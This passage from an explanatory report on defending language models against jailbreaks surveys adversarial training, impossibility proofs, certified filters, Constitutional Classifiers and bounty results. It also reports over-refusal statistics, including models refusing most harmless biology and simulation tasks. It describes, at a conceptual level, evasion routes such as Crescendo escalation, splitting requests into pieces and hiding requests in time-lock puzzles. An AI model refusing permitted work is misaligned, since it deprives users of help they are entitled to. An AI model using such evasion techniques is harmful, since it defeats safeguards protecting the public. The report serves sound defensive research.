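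In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a bad reward for open-ended prompts. It gave the model points for phrases such as "I am sorry", and both the ordinary model and the one with AIR learned to score well on it. Under a stricter judge, the ordinary model was still unsafe, while the model with AIR behaved much better. Reliable anchors may therefore help when the judge for open-ended answers is easy to fool.

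### Whether the attackers adapted

The published AIR tests use common jailbreak templates and rewordings written in advance. No attacker revised the prompts after seeing the trained model's replies. The gains therefore apply to unfamiliar prompts from a prepared test, and may be much smaller against an attacker who can keep trying new prompts until one works.

The tests of DAT were tougher. The program that optimizes strings does so against the model under attack, and the model that rewords requests could revise them for up to 20 rounds. But these are standard attacks that predate DAT, and the diffusion attack used a prepared set of prompts. None of them was designed to exploit the way DAT trains a model. This matters because the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defenses tested, including a model trained against prompt injection that had resisted nearly all fixed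 attacks.

The training can't rule out such a result. The inner search is meant to find the most damaging change, but it stops after 20 steps for Llama and 40 for Qwen. If it misses a more damaging change, the outer update isn't designed to correct the model's response to it. A low loss during training therefore shows only that the model withstands the changes the search found. Once the developer releases the model, its parameters stay fixed, while attackers can search for much longer and use methods that the training never included.

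## Can any method guarantee safety for every prompt?

No published method appears to guarantee that a useful general-purpose model is safe for every prompt, although a model that refuses every request would be. Adversarial training can't provide this guarantee, because the search for damaging inputs may miss the worst ones. Researchers have therefore looked for proofs, which could cover attacks that nobody has tried. Some proofs show that a type of safeguard must fail under certain assumptions. Others give guarantees, but only for a limited set of prompts or against something narrower than harm.

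### Models as mixtures of good and bad behavior

Safety training makes bad behavior rare, but it may not put that behavior out of an attacker's reach. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study this by treating a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

probability of text s = w × bad(s) + (1 − w) × good(s)

Here bad(s) is the probability of the text under a source that behaves badly, good(s) is its probability under one that behaves well, and w is the weight of the bad source before the model has read anything. A prompt changes the weights. By Bayes's rule, the odds of the bad source after prompt s are

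w/(1 − w) × bad(s)/good(s)

so a prompt that is much more typical of the bad source makes the model continue as the bad source would.

Wolf and colleagues assume that each further sentence from the bad source raises the logarithm of bad(s)/good(s) by at least β (beta) on average. If w is one in a billion and β is 5, each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad source by about 148. Its weight is then 0.3% after three sentences, 33% after four and 99% after five.

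The theorem gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). It assumes that the bad source's average score is at most some negative number γ (gamma), whatever the prompt. For any margin η (eta), there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + η. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

(ln(1/w) + ln(1/η) + ln 4) / β

With η = 0.1, the prompt in the example needs about five sentences. If safety training made the bad source another billion times rarer, the prompt would need only about nine.

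Common safeguards lengthen the prompt needed to elicit bad behavior, but they don't rule it out. A system prompt that encourages good behavior increases the required length in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals make the good source more likely, so the user has to write more. Generating n answers and keeping the best one adds only (ln n)/β sentences to the required length, or about 1.4 for a thousand answers in the example.

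Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract a bad source from a real model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly. Given about three sentences from the copy, the original model began to behave like it, close to what the theory predicted from their estimates of w and β. A standard system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. These tests covered disagreeable and anti-immigration statements, so they don't show that a few sentences would be enough to get correct instructions for a weapon.

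A model can also have a nonzero probability of giving harmful answers without the theorem applying to it. For example, if a model gave a harmful answer 0.1% of the time after every possible prompt, no prompt could make it worse, so it couldn't be a mixture of the required kind. In real models, f(x) does vary enormously between prompts, but nobody knows how closely these models fit the theorem's assumptions. The most doubtful assumption may be that the bad source behaves badly after every prompt.

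The theorem covers a model with fixed parameters and no filters. It proves that a damaging prompt exists, but an attacker still has to find it. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could in theory protect the model, but by their estimates the limit would have to be far too short to be practical.

### Harmful requests that a filter can't recognize

Filters meant to block damaging prompts can also fail, as Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main theorem concerns input filters that run much faster than the model and let most harmless prompts through. They show that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, some model has a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the harmless source.

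The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996. These puzzles are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working at once. In the standard version, the solver squares a number t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes.

In a toy version, n is 77, the starting number is 2 and t is 10. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can instead divide 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. With enormous primes and a very large t, this shortcut is still quick, while everyone else apparently has to do all the squarings. Nobody has proved that there is no other fast method, so the theorem depends on the assumption that there isn't one.

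In the construction, the attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and hides it in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and answer the request, but the filter doesn't. To any fast filter, these prompts are statistically almost identical to harmless ones, so it blocks both at nearly the same rate. A filter that blocks 1% of harmless prompts will stop only about 1% of the hidden requests.

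Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in this proof is contrived, since it is designed to look for hidden puzzles. The theorem shows that no general recipe can produce a fast, reliable input filter for every possible model. It doesn't show that any commercial model looks for such puzzles, or that the classifiers developers now use are ineffective. Ball and colleagues argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that had seemed theoretical.

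Two further theorems cover more powerful filters, including some that run longer than the model. In the proofs, the model helps the attacker through a secret or public key, so the theorems are most relevant to a company that uses a model from a developer it doesn't trust.

An output filter might still stop the harm in the main construction, because the model's final answer is openly harmful. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, but it applies when harm is hard to detect. They define harm by an oracle, an imaginary judge that neither the model nor the filter can consult. They point out that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognize. The theorem is therefore more relevant to a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers than to plain instructions for a bomb.

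The results also do not rule out safeguards that examine the model's internal workings, or input filters as powerful as the model. But Ball and colleagues question why anyone would use an untrusted model if they had a trustworthy filter of equal ability.

### Certificates for prompts near a given prompt

A certificate is a proof that a system keeps some property under every change of a stated kind. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced a certified input filter called erase-and-check. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

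1. Delete the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens.
2. Run a safety filter on the full prompt and on each shortened version.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

Suppose the filter recognizes a harmful request, and an attacker disguises it by adding up to d tokens at the end. One of the shortened versions that the system checks is the original request, so the system blocks the prompt whatever the attacker added. Under this kind of attack, the system therefore catches at least the share of harmful requests that the filter catches without an attack. With Llama 2 as the filter and d = 20, this guaranteed minimum was 92%, and the system passed 97% of safe prompts. A small classifier trained for the task reached 100% and 98%.

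The number of checks rises steeply if the attacker has more freedom in where to put the extra tokens. For a 100-token prompt and d = 20, the system needs 21 checks if the extra tokens can come only at the end, about 2,000 if they form one block anywhere in the prompt, and more than 10²⁰ if the attacker can scatter them.

Deleting words can also make a harmless prompt look dangerous. For example, "How do I kill a process on Linux?" eventually becomes "How do I kill". Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training their classifier on shortened versions of safe prompts. The certificate also covers only added tokens, which is a more serious limitation. It gives no protection if an attacker rewords the request and the filter doesn't recognize the new wording.

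Smoothing can also defend against changes to existing tokens. It makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses to them, for instance by majority vote. SmoothLLM, an early version from 2023, changes random characters. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes random tokens instead, and calculates how many changed tokens the defense can withstand.

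Suppose an attacker has changed 5 of a prompt's 100 tokens, and each copy keeps a random 10. The probability that a copy contains none of the changed tokens is

(95 choose 10) / (100 choose 10) ≈ 58%

If most copies avoid the tokens the attacker changed, and the model refuses all of those copies, refusals will win a majority vote over a large number of copies, however the model responds to the rest. If the attacker has changed 20 tokens, only about 10% of copies avoid them, so this argument no longer works.

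The model also has to recognize a harmful request from a small part of its text, so Cheng and colleagues retrain it to cope with missing words. In their tests on Llama-3, the success rate of one family of optimized attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, though the lower figure is not a certified limit. The model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the theory to smoothing defenses in general and adds a "rectify" stage to preserve more of the model's helpfulness.

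Erase-and-check and smoothing both measure distance between prompts in tokens or characters. Rewriting a whole request in a more persuasive style changes most of its tokens, so their guarantees don't cover the new version.

### A limit that holds for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider services with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions, and limit the probability of answers on other subjects. Their method doesn't require measuring distances between prompts.

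Their method, VALID, compares the main model with a small guide model trained only on text from the service's domain. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the main model gives answer y to prompt x, and g(y) the probability of the same answer under the guide model. The guide never receives the prompt. The system works as follows:

1. The main model drafts an answer y with N tokens.
2. The system returns the answer if log₂(p(y|x)/g(y)) ≤ kN, where k is a threshold the developer chooses.
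3. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to T times in all, after which the system declines to answer.

The guarantee follows from the second step. The system can return y only if p(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × g(y). Since p(y|x) is also the probability of drafting y, the probability of drafting and accepting it on any one try is no higher than this. Adding up the T tries gives

probability of returning y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × g(y)

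The prompt x doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the limit holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

Suppose there are two answers of 10 tokens each, one about medicine and one about tax fraud. The main model gives each token a probability of 0.1 in both answers. The guide gives each token a probability of 0.05 in the medical answer and 0.01 in the tax answer. Let k be 2 and T be 1.

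| | Medical answer | Tax fraud answer |
|---|---|---|
| log₂(p/g) per token | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Accepted when k = 2? | Yes | No |
| Limit for any prompt, (4 × g per token)¹⁰ | 0.2¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁷ | 0.04¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴ |

A prompt that makes the main model more likely to write the tax answer would only raise the ratio further above the threshold. To get the answer accepted, an attacker has to make the main model less likely to write it, with an average probability of at most 0.04 per token. The model would then draft that exact answer only about once in 10¹⁴ attempts.

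Emde and colleagues built a medical system from Llama-3-8B and a guide with 184 million parameters. Their examples of unwanted output were answers to questions on other subjects, such as geography. When k was set so that the system rejected 10% of proper medical answers, the limit was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the unwanted answers. Lowering the limit to 10⁻⁵ for all of them meant rejecting about 15% of proper answers. The main model scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. When the system also had to accept the correct answer, the score fell to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

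Each limit applies to one exact string, but there can be a vast number of ways to write the same harmful advice. Suppose the guide gives all unwanted 10-token answers together a probability of one in a billion. With k = 2 and T = 1, their limits add up to 2²⁰/10⁹, or about 0.1%. For 20-token answers with the same total probability, the sum is 2⁴⁰/10⁹, or about 1,100, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

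Emde and colleagues consider a limit on the total probability of unwanted answers impractical to calculate, because nobody can list them all. They instead report the highest limit for any single answer in a test set. For a service that receives 10 requests per second, they suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ to keep unwanted answers from such a set to about one a year. That limit is low enough for a single answer, which could appear at most about 0.3 times a year, but it would allow a set of 1,000 answers to appear about 300 times a year in total.

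The guide also can't detect whether an answer suits the question. "Once a year" may be a good answer about filing tax returns but a bad one about showering. A small guide may also fail to distinguish sentences that have similar wording but opposite meanings. Domain certification can therefore keep a medical chatbot from discussing tax fraud, but it can't ensure that the chatbot's medical advice is safe. It is also of little use for a general assistant, whose domain includes almost every subject.

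### Certificates for conversations

Domain certification holds whatever the earlier messages were, but it covers only one answer at a time. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, seek a lower limit on the probability that a whole conversation stays safe. If each turn has at least a 95% chance of being safe, whatever came before, the probability that all 10 turns of a conversation are safe is at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For 20 turns, the limit falls to about 36%. They prove that no higher limit is possible without further assumptions, because in some systems the risk on each turn is independent of the others.

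To improve on this, they group conversations with similar meanings into clusters and treat moves between clusters separately. In one of their examples, each turn within a cluster is safe at least 98% of the time, and each move between clusters at least 70%. A 20-turn conversation with three moves is then safe throughout at least 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or 24%, of the time. Using a single worst-case figure of 90% for every turn would lower that minimum to 12%.

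They calculated limits for six models, four of which appear below. They also tested the models against Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless messages and gradually escalates.

| Model | Turns | Calculated minimum probability of staying safe | Conversations that stayed safe under Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 51% | 74% |
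| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 28% | 58% |
| Vicuna-7B | 10 | 8% | 30% |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 | 2% | 22% |

The attacker can adapt to the model's replies, but in the experiments every message had to stay within five character edits of a reference message. Crescendo breaks this rule, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover it, even though the models did better than the calculated limits. The limits are also less certain than the theorem, which requires the worst case over all safe states of the conversation. The researchers estimated their figures from 100 samples per cluster, and they formed the clusters from safe conversations, which may not include the situations an attacker would create.

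Even if the limits are exact, a 55% minimum is much too weak for dangerous subjects because it allows almost half of conversations to become unsafe.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, certify an average instead of a worst case. For each harmful goal, they prepare 100 related but less harmful questions and define several methods for randomly drawing conversations from them. One method picks questions independently and sometimes adds a jailbreak. Another moves between questions with similar meanings, and another accounts for the model's refusals. They sample 50 conversations for each goal and method and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a catastrophic answer.

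With the jailbreak method, the median interval for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime was 72% to 94%, while the interval for Amazon's Nova Premier was 0% to 7%. Fifty conversations without a failure would give an interval of 0% to 7%. Claude Sonnet 4 had an interval of 3% to 21% with the jailbreak method, but 20% to 47% when questions were chosen based partly on its refusals.

These certificates are better at proving danger than safety. The most harmful conversation in a set is at least as harmful as the average. A lower limit of 72% on the average therefore also applies to the worst case, but the upper limit of 7% does not.

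The narrowest certificates cover a single prompt x. Nazeri and colleagues calculate rigorous upper and lower bounds on f(x). Ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero, so their method guides the model toward harmful answers to prove a higher one.

### What the proofs use in place of harm

Every certificate needs a substitute for harm that a computer or a human judge can apply:

| Certificate | Prompts covered | Substitute for harm |
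|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Harmful requests that the filter recognizes, with up to d added tokens | The filter's verdict |
| Domain certification | Every prompt | Membership in a set of unwanted answers |
| Multi-turn certificate | Conversations whose messages are all within a few character edits of reference messages | Refusal phrases and a list of unsafe keywords |
| Conversation sampling | Random conversations from a stated distribution over 100 questions | GPT-4o's verdict |
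| Limits on f(x) | One prompt | The verdict of a chosen judge |

The choice of substitute can change the result. When Liu and colleagues replaced their keyword list with a trained classifier, the calculated limit for Llama-2-7B over five turns fell from 36% to 33%, while the share of conversations that stayed safe under Crescendo rose from 55% to 59%.

The impossibility proofs also assume a definition of harm. Wolf and colleagues assume that every sentence has a true behavior score, though they acknowledge that real scoring is more complex and often ambiguous. Ball and colleagues rely on their oracle to determine what is harmful.

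There is no agreed formal definition to replace these substitutes, partly because harm depends on more than the text. "Take two tablets every four hours" is good advice for one medicine and could be fatal for another.

Even very strict control over a model's output doesn't guarantee safety for every prompt. Suppose a service can give only 50 answers, all approved by experts. It is easy to prove that no prompt will produce anything else. But if one of the answers is "Yes", a user could ask whether two cleaning products are safe to mix, be told "Yes", and end up in the hospital.

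## What do stricter constraints cost ordinary users?

A service limited to 50 approved answers would be useless for most of what people ask a chatbot. Real safeguards are far less restrictive, but they still block some harmless requests, add computing costs and sometimes switch users to a weaker model. These drawbacks affect everyone who uses the service, although hostile prompts are probably a small part of its traffic.

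### Why preparing for the worst lowers average performance

If DRO picks a model other than the one with the best average under P, ordinary users get the same average or a worse one. In the earlier invented example, the model DRO picked gave 100 more harmful answers per million ordinary prompts than the original. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim named this kind of loss in the title of a 2004 paper, *The Price of Robustness*.

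Kuhn and colleagues warn that robust optimization can be too conservative for practical use, because it ignores how unlikely the worst case is. Bertsimas and Sim made it less conservative by letting the planner choose how many things to assume can go wrong at once. Suppose a project has ten costs, each normally 100 but 120 at worst. Planning for the worst case requires a budget of 1,200, while allowing for any three costs to reach their maximum requires only 1,060. If each cost has an independent 10% chance of reaching its maximum, the smaller budget is enough about 99% of the time.

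That saving depends on chance. An attacker who could influence the costs would push all ten to their maximum. Similarly, if a developer relies on two filters rarely failing on the same prompt, attackers may look for prompts that get past both.

Robust training can also fail to make a classifier more robust. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied classifiers trained for the worst distribution within a φ-divergence ball around the training data. They proved that if the goal is to make as few mistakes as possible, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate also has the lowest worst-case error rate. As in the earlier bounds, the worst-case rate depends only on the ordinary rate, and it rises with that rate until it reaches 100%, where classifiers tie. With a chi-squared divergence of 1, for example, an ordinary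 error rate of 1% can rise to 10.9%, and one of 2% can rise to 16%.

In practice, training minimizes a smooth loss rather than the number of mistakes. For classifiers with a single numerical output, Hu and colleagues show that any solution reached by robust training is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers, but the goal of training is generally still the best classifier for the training distribution.

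The problem arises partly because a φ-divergence ball allows any reweighting of individual cases. Hu and colleagues recommend assuming more about how the distribution will shift. The invented example assumed that only the share of disguised prompts could grow, which made the replacement the better choice under DRO.

### Comparing a policy with the best alternative

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that standard DRO is too pessimistic because it looks at a policy's worst result in isolation. A policy here is the model's rule for choosing answers. In some circumstances every policy would do badly, and preparing for those can mean giving up a lot elsewhere. Their method, distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO), minimizes the worst-case regret:

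regret = reward of the best policy − reward of the chosen policy

Both rewards assume the same circumstances.

The uncertainty in this work concerns rewards, not prompts. A reward model only estimates what people want, and a language model trained too hard against it can earn higher and higher scores while its real quality falls. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with estimated rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and an opponent can change these rewards by a total of δ. Under DRO, the opponent lowers the reward of the answer the model gives most often, so the model spreads its answers out. Under DRRO, the opponent raises the reward of an answer the model has neglected. The best policies are then:

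| δ | Method | Answer worth 3 | Answer worth 2 | Answer worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | DRO | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | DRRO | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 8 | DRO | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 8 | DRRO | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

At δ = 8, DRO gives the worst answer as often as the best one. DRRO also hedges, but it still favors answers with higher estimated rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, DRRO gets at least as much true reward as DRO.

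The test used a language model with half a billion parameters and a separate reward model to score quality. Peak improvement over the starting model was 1.43 for the best version of DRRO, 1.27 for GRPO (an ordinary training method) and 0.79 for DRO (the standard worst-case method). DRO's improvement in this test was more than a third smaller than GRPO's. A simpler version of DRRO reached only 1.17, so using regret didn't guarantee a gain over GRPO.

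These experiments don't show how DRRO would handle jailbreaks, because the training and evaluation prompts come from the same distribution. Regret may also be a poor measure for severe harms, since it doesn't include any failure that the best available policy would share.

### When hostile prompts are rare

If 100 of every million prompts are hostile, a filter that catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 99 hostile prompts and about 10,000 harmless ones. About 99% of the prompts it blocks are therefore harmless, even though it classifies 99% of all prompts correctly.

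The result changes a great deal with the rate of false refusals. If the filter still catches 99 hostile prompts, the numbers are:

| Share of harmless prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked per million | Hostile share of all blocked prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the filter blocks about 101 harmless prompts for each hostile one it stops. Blocking that many would be excessive if the filter only prevented rude answers, but it might be acceptable to prevent help with a weapon. The benefit is also smaller than it looks, because the people who sent the 99 blocked hostile prompts can try again.

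Counting mistakes is a bad way to choose such a filter. The service makes 10,000 mistakes per million prompts with the filter and 100 without it. Hu and colleagues' theorem implies that minimizing a robust objective based on a φ-divergence ball would also lead to choosing no filter. The developer has to give missed attacks more weight than false refusals, or set a separate limit on each.

An average false-refusal rate, like an average failure rate, can be low even when one group is badly affected. If 2% of harmless prompts are about biology, and a filter blocks half of those and nothing else, the average is only 1%.

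### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed record of how the burden on ordinary users changed as it developed one set of filters. The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks that would give people detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first versions. The researchers start with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids helping someone acquire restricted ones. A model without safety training uses the list to write harmless and harmful examples, which the researchers then translate, reword and disguise. They use these examples to train an input classifier and an output classifier, which reads each answer while the model is still writing it.

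The first prototype was built to be robust more than useful. Anthropic and HackerOne, a company that runs programs paying people to find security flaws, invited 405 people to attack the prototype. The 183 who took part spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot.

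Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted content and adjusted the thresholds. A version covering all four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74% of traffic. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%. It reduced the success rate of computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. To choose this version's thresholds, the researchers capped false positives on several test sets, then caught as many jailbreaks as they could within those caps.

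The 0.38-point increase was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the increase was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false positives on questions about chemistry. All 4,700 hours of attacks were against the prototype, so they don't show how well the versions that need less compute would have resisted attack.

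In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system with eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got past all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same results and describes the four winners as teams. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

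The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could respond to attacks on a live service. But a real attacker wouldn't have to stop after seven days or report the jailbreak to the company.

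### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that the original filters were vulnerable to attacks that split a request into innocent-looking pieces or disguised the answer. The output classifier checked answers without the prompt, so it could miss coded ones. Replacing the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt, worked better but increased the computation the safeguards required by 50%.

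A two-stage cascade reduced the amount of computation needed. The first stage uses little computation to check every conversation, and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the language model has already calculated while writing its answer. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier and decides whether to block.

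A two-stage cascade can reduce false refusals because it refuses a harmless prompt only if both stages flag it. If the first stage escalates 5.5% of harmless prompts and the second blocks 1% of those, the cascade refuses 0.055% of harmless prompts. But a hostile prompt succeeds if it gets past either stage. If each stage catches 95% of the hostile prompts it receives, the cascade catches only about 90%.

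| System | Computing cost of safeguards (original = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system added only about 1% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic measured the refusal rate by running the system alongside its live service for a month without letting it block anyone. In about 1,736 hours of trying, attackers found no universal jailbreak and one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

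Compute use falls sharply, but the drop in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues also list a rate of 0.073% for their own version of the original design, which would make the fall only about a third. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than either of the two intermediate ones.

The evidence of greater robustness also rests on small numbers. If the final system were as vulnerable as the original design, testers would still have about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The prizes and questions also changed between some rounds. Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the program found one using considerable effort and automated tools.

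A refusal rate of 0.05% is low for an average user, but a service with a billion prompts a day would refuse 500,000 of them. Some of those would be hostile, so the false-refusal rate is somewhat lower. The refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. According to an Anthropic help page, encoded text, long and complicated standing instructions, and the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program can all trigger Claude Sonnet 4.5's filters.

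### How often do current models refuse harmless requests?

Researchers measure false refusals with collections of harmless prompts that look harmful. Two of the best known are XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024). Recent models do well on XSTest. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, and they refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest prompts. The original Llama3-8B in the adversarial training experiments complied with only 66%.

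Low refusal rates on a well-known test may partly reflect developers' efforts to pass it. On a newer collection, FalseReject, Jordan found refusal rates of 15.2% to 45.2%. On a difficult subset of OR-Bench, Claude Opus 5 itself refused 6.2% of prompts, and Anthropic's filters blocked another 17.4%. Testing the model without its filters would have missed most of these rejections.

Specialists can face much higher refusal rates. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on biology research, *GlobeBench* (2026) on simulating environments in text, and *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) on laboratory procedures.

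| Test | Model | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| *RefusalBench*, harmless prompts only | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% |
| *GlobeBench* | Claude Fable 5 | 80.2% |
| *GlobeBench* | Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% |
| *GlobeBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% |
| *GlobeBench* | Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.9% |
| *BenchBench-Protocol* | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7.1% |
| *BenchBench-Protocol* | Claude Opus 5 | 0% |
| *BenchBench-Protocol* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% |

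Opus 5 refused none of the 1,490 laboratory requests but almost two-thirds of the simulation tasks. Restrictions on cybersecurity content caused nearly all of those refusals, which a user would have had trouble predicting from the subject matter. The *RefusalBench* figure is less precise than it looks, because it comes from 12 prompts, each tried five times.

A low refusal rate isn't necessarily a good result. In the standard version of *RefusalBench*, DeepSeek R1 refused nothing in 180 trials, which included both harmless and borderline prompts. Refusing nothing avoids obstructing legitimate researchers, but it also provides no protection against misuse by anyone else.

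How much a refusal hurts users depends partly on whether they still get an answer. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to hand blocked requests to a less capable model. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found no sign of this handoff among 1,945 refusals through the API, the interface that programs use. On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, Fable 5 answered so few questions that its accuracy could be calculated on only six responses. The three other models tested refused none.

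### Can the trade-off improve?

Loosening a filter's threshold reduces false refusals but lets more attacks through. A better filter reduces one of these errors without increasing the other. Sharma and colleagues found that, at a fixed false-positive rate, classifiers generally caught more jailbreaks when they were larger or trained on more data. Cunningham and colleagues compared filters that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations and found that a probe combined with a separate classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Both comparisons used fixed collections of attacks, so the gains may be smaller against attackers who adapt.

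Changes to released models are harder to interpret. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions, including, as a safety margin, requests that were very likely harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%. The company checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests but gave no miss rate, so the effect on safety is unclear.

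Fable 5.1 refused about half as many *GlobeBench* tasks as Fable 5, but adaptive search succeeded against it more often in Franco's jailbreak tests. The two sets of tests covered different subjects, and the attacker model had changed, so these results don't prove that fewer refusals made the model easier to attack, but the fall in refusals can't be counted as a pure gain.

Adaptive attackers can also force developers to accept more false refusals. Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards against its use in developing advanced language models. After complaints, Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to tell users when these were triggered. The company explained, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic told Fortune (2026)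 that "users may experience more false positives" while it refined the classifiers.

Developers can reduce the total number of harmless prompts blocked by applying strict limits only to the most dangerous subjects. In the base-rate example, suppose 20,000 of the million prompts concern such a subject, including all 100 hostile ones. A filter with the same error rates, applied only to these prompts, would still stop 99 hostile prompts but block only about 200 harmless ones instead of 10,000. This works only if the system can identify the subject reliably, even when an attacker tries to hide it. It also doesn't help specialists in that subject, because the filter would still block 1% of their harmless prompts.

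Looser limits for verified users could help specialists. In its announcement of *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites life scientists and security teams to apply for advanced capabilities through separate verification programs. Its Fable models still block professional biology research, but the company has begun enrolling life scientists in a program, developed with the US government, that gives them access to its more capable Mythos models.

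Verification introduces two more error rates: the share of legitimate researchers it turns away or discourages, and the share of malicious applicants it lets in. Even a very low rate of the second kind could matter, because an attacker who got a verified account by deception or theft would face weaker safeguards than an ordinary user.

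## What standards do developers and governments apply?

For the most dangerous subjects, developers and governments mostly use standards stricter than a limit on the average but looser than a limit on every prompt. Some measure how much effort an attacker needs, and others measure how much a successful jailbreak would help the attacker.

### How many tries can an attacker afford?

If each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

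1 − (1 − p)^N

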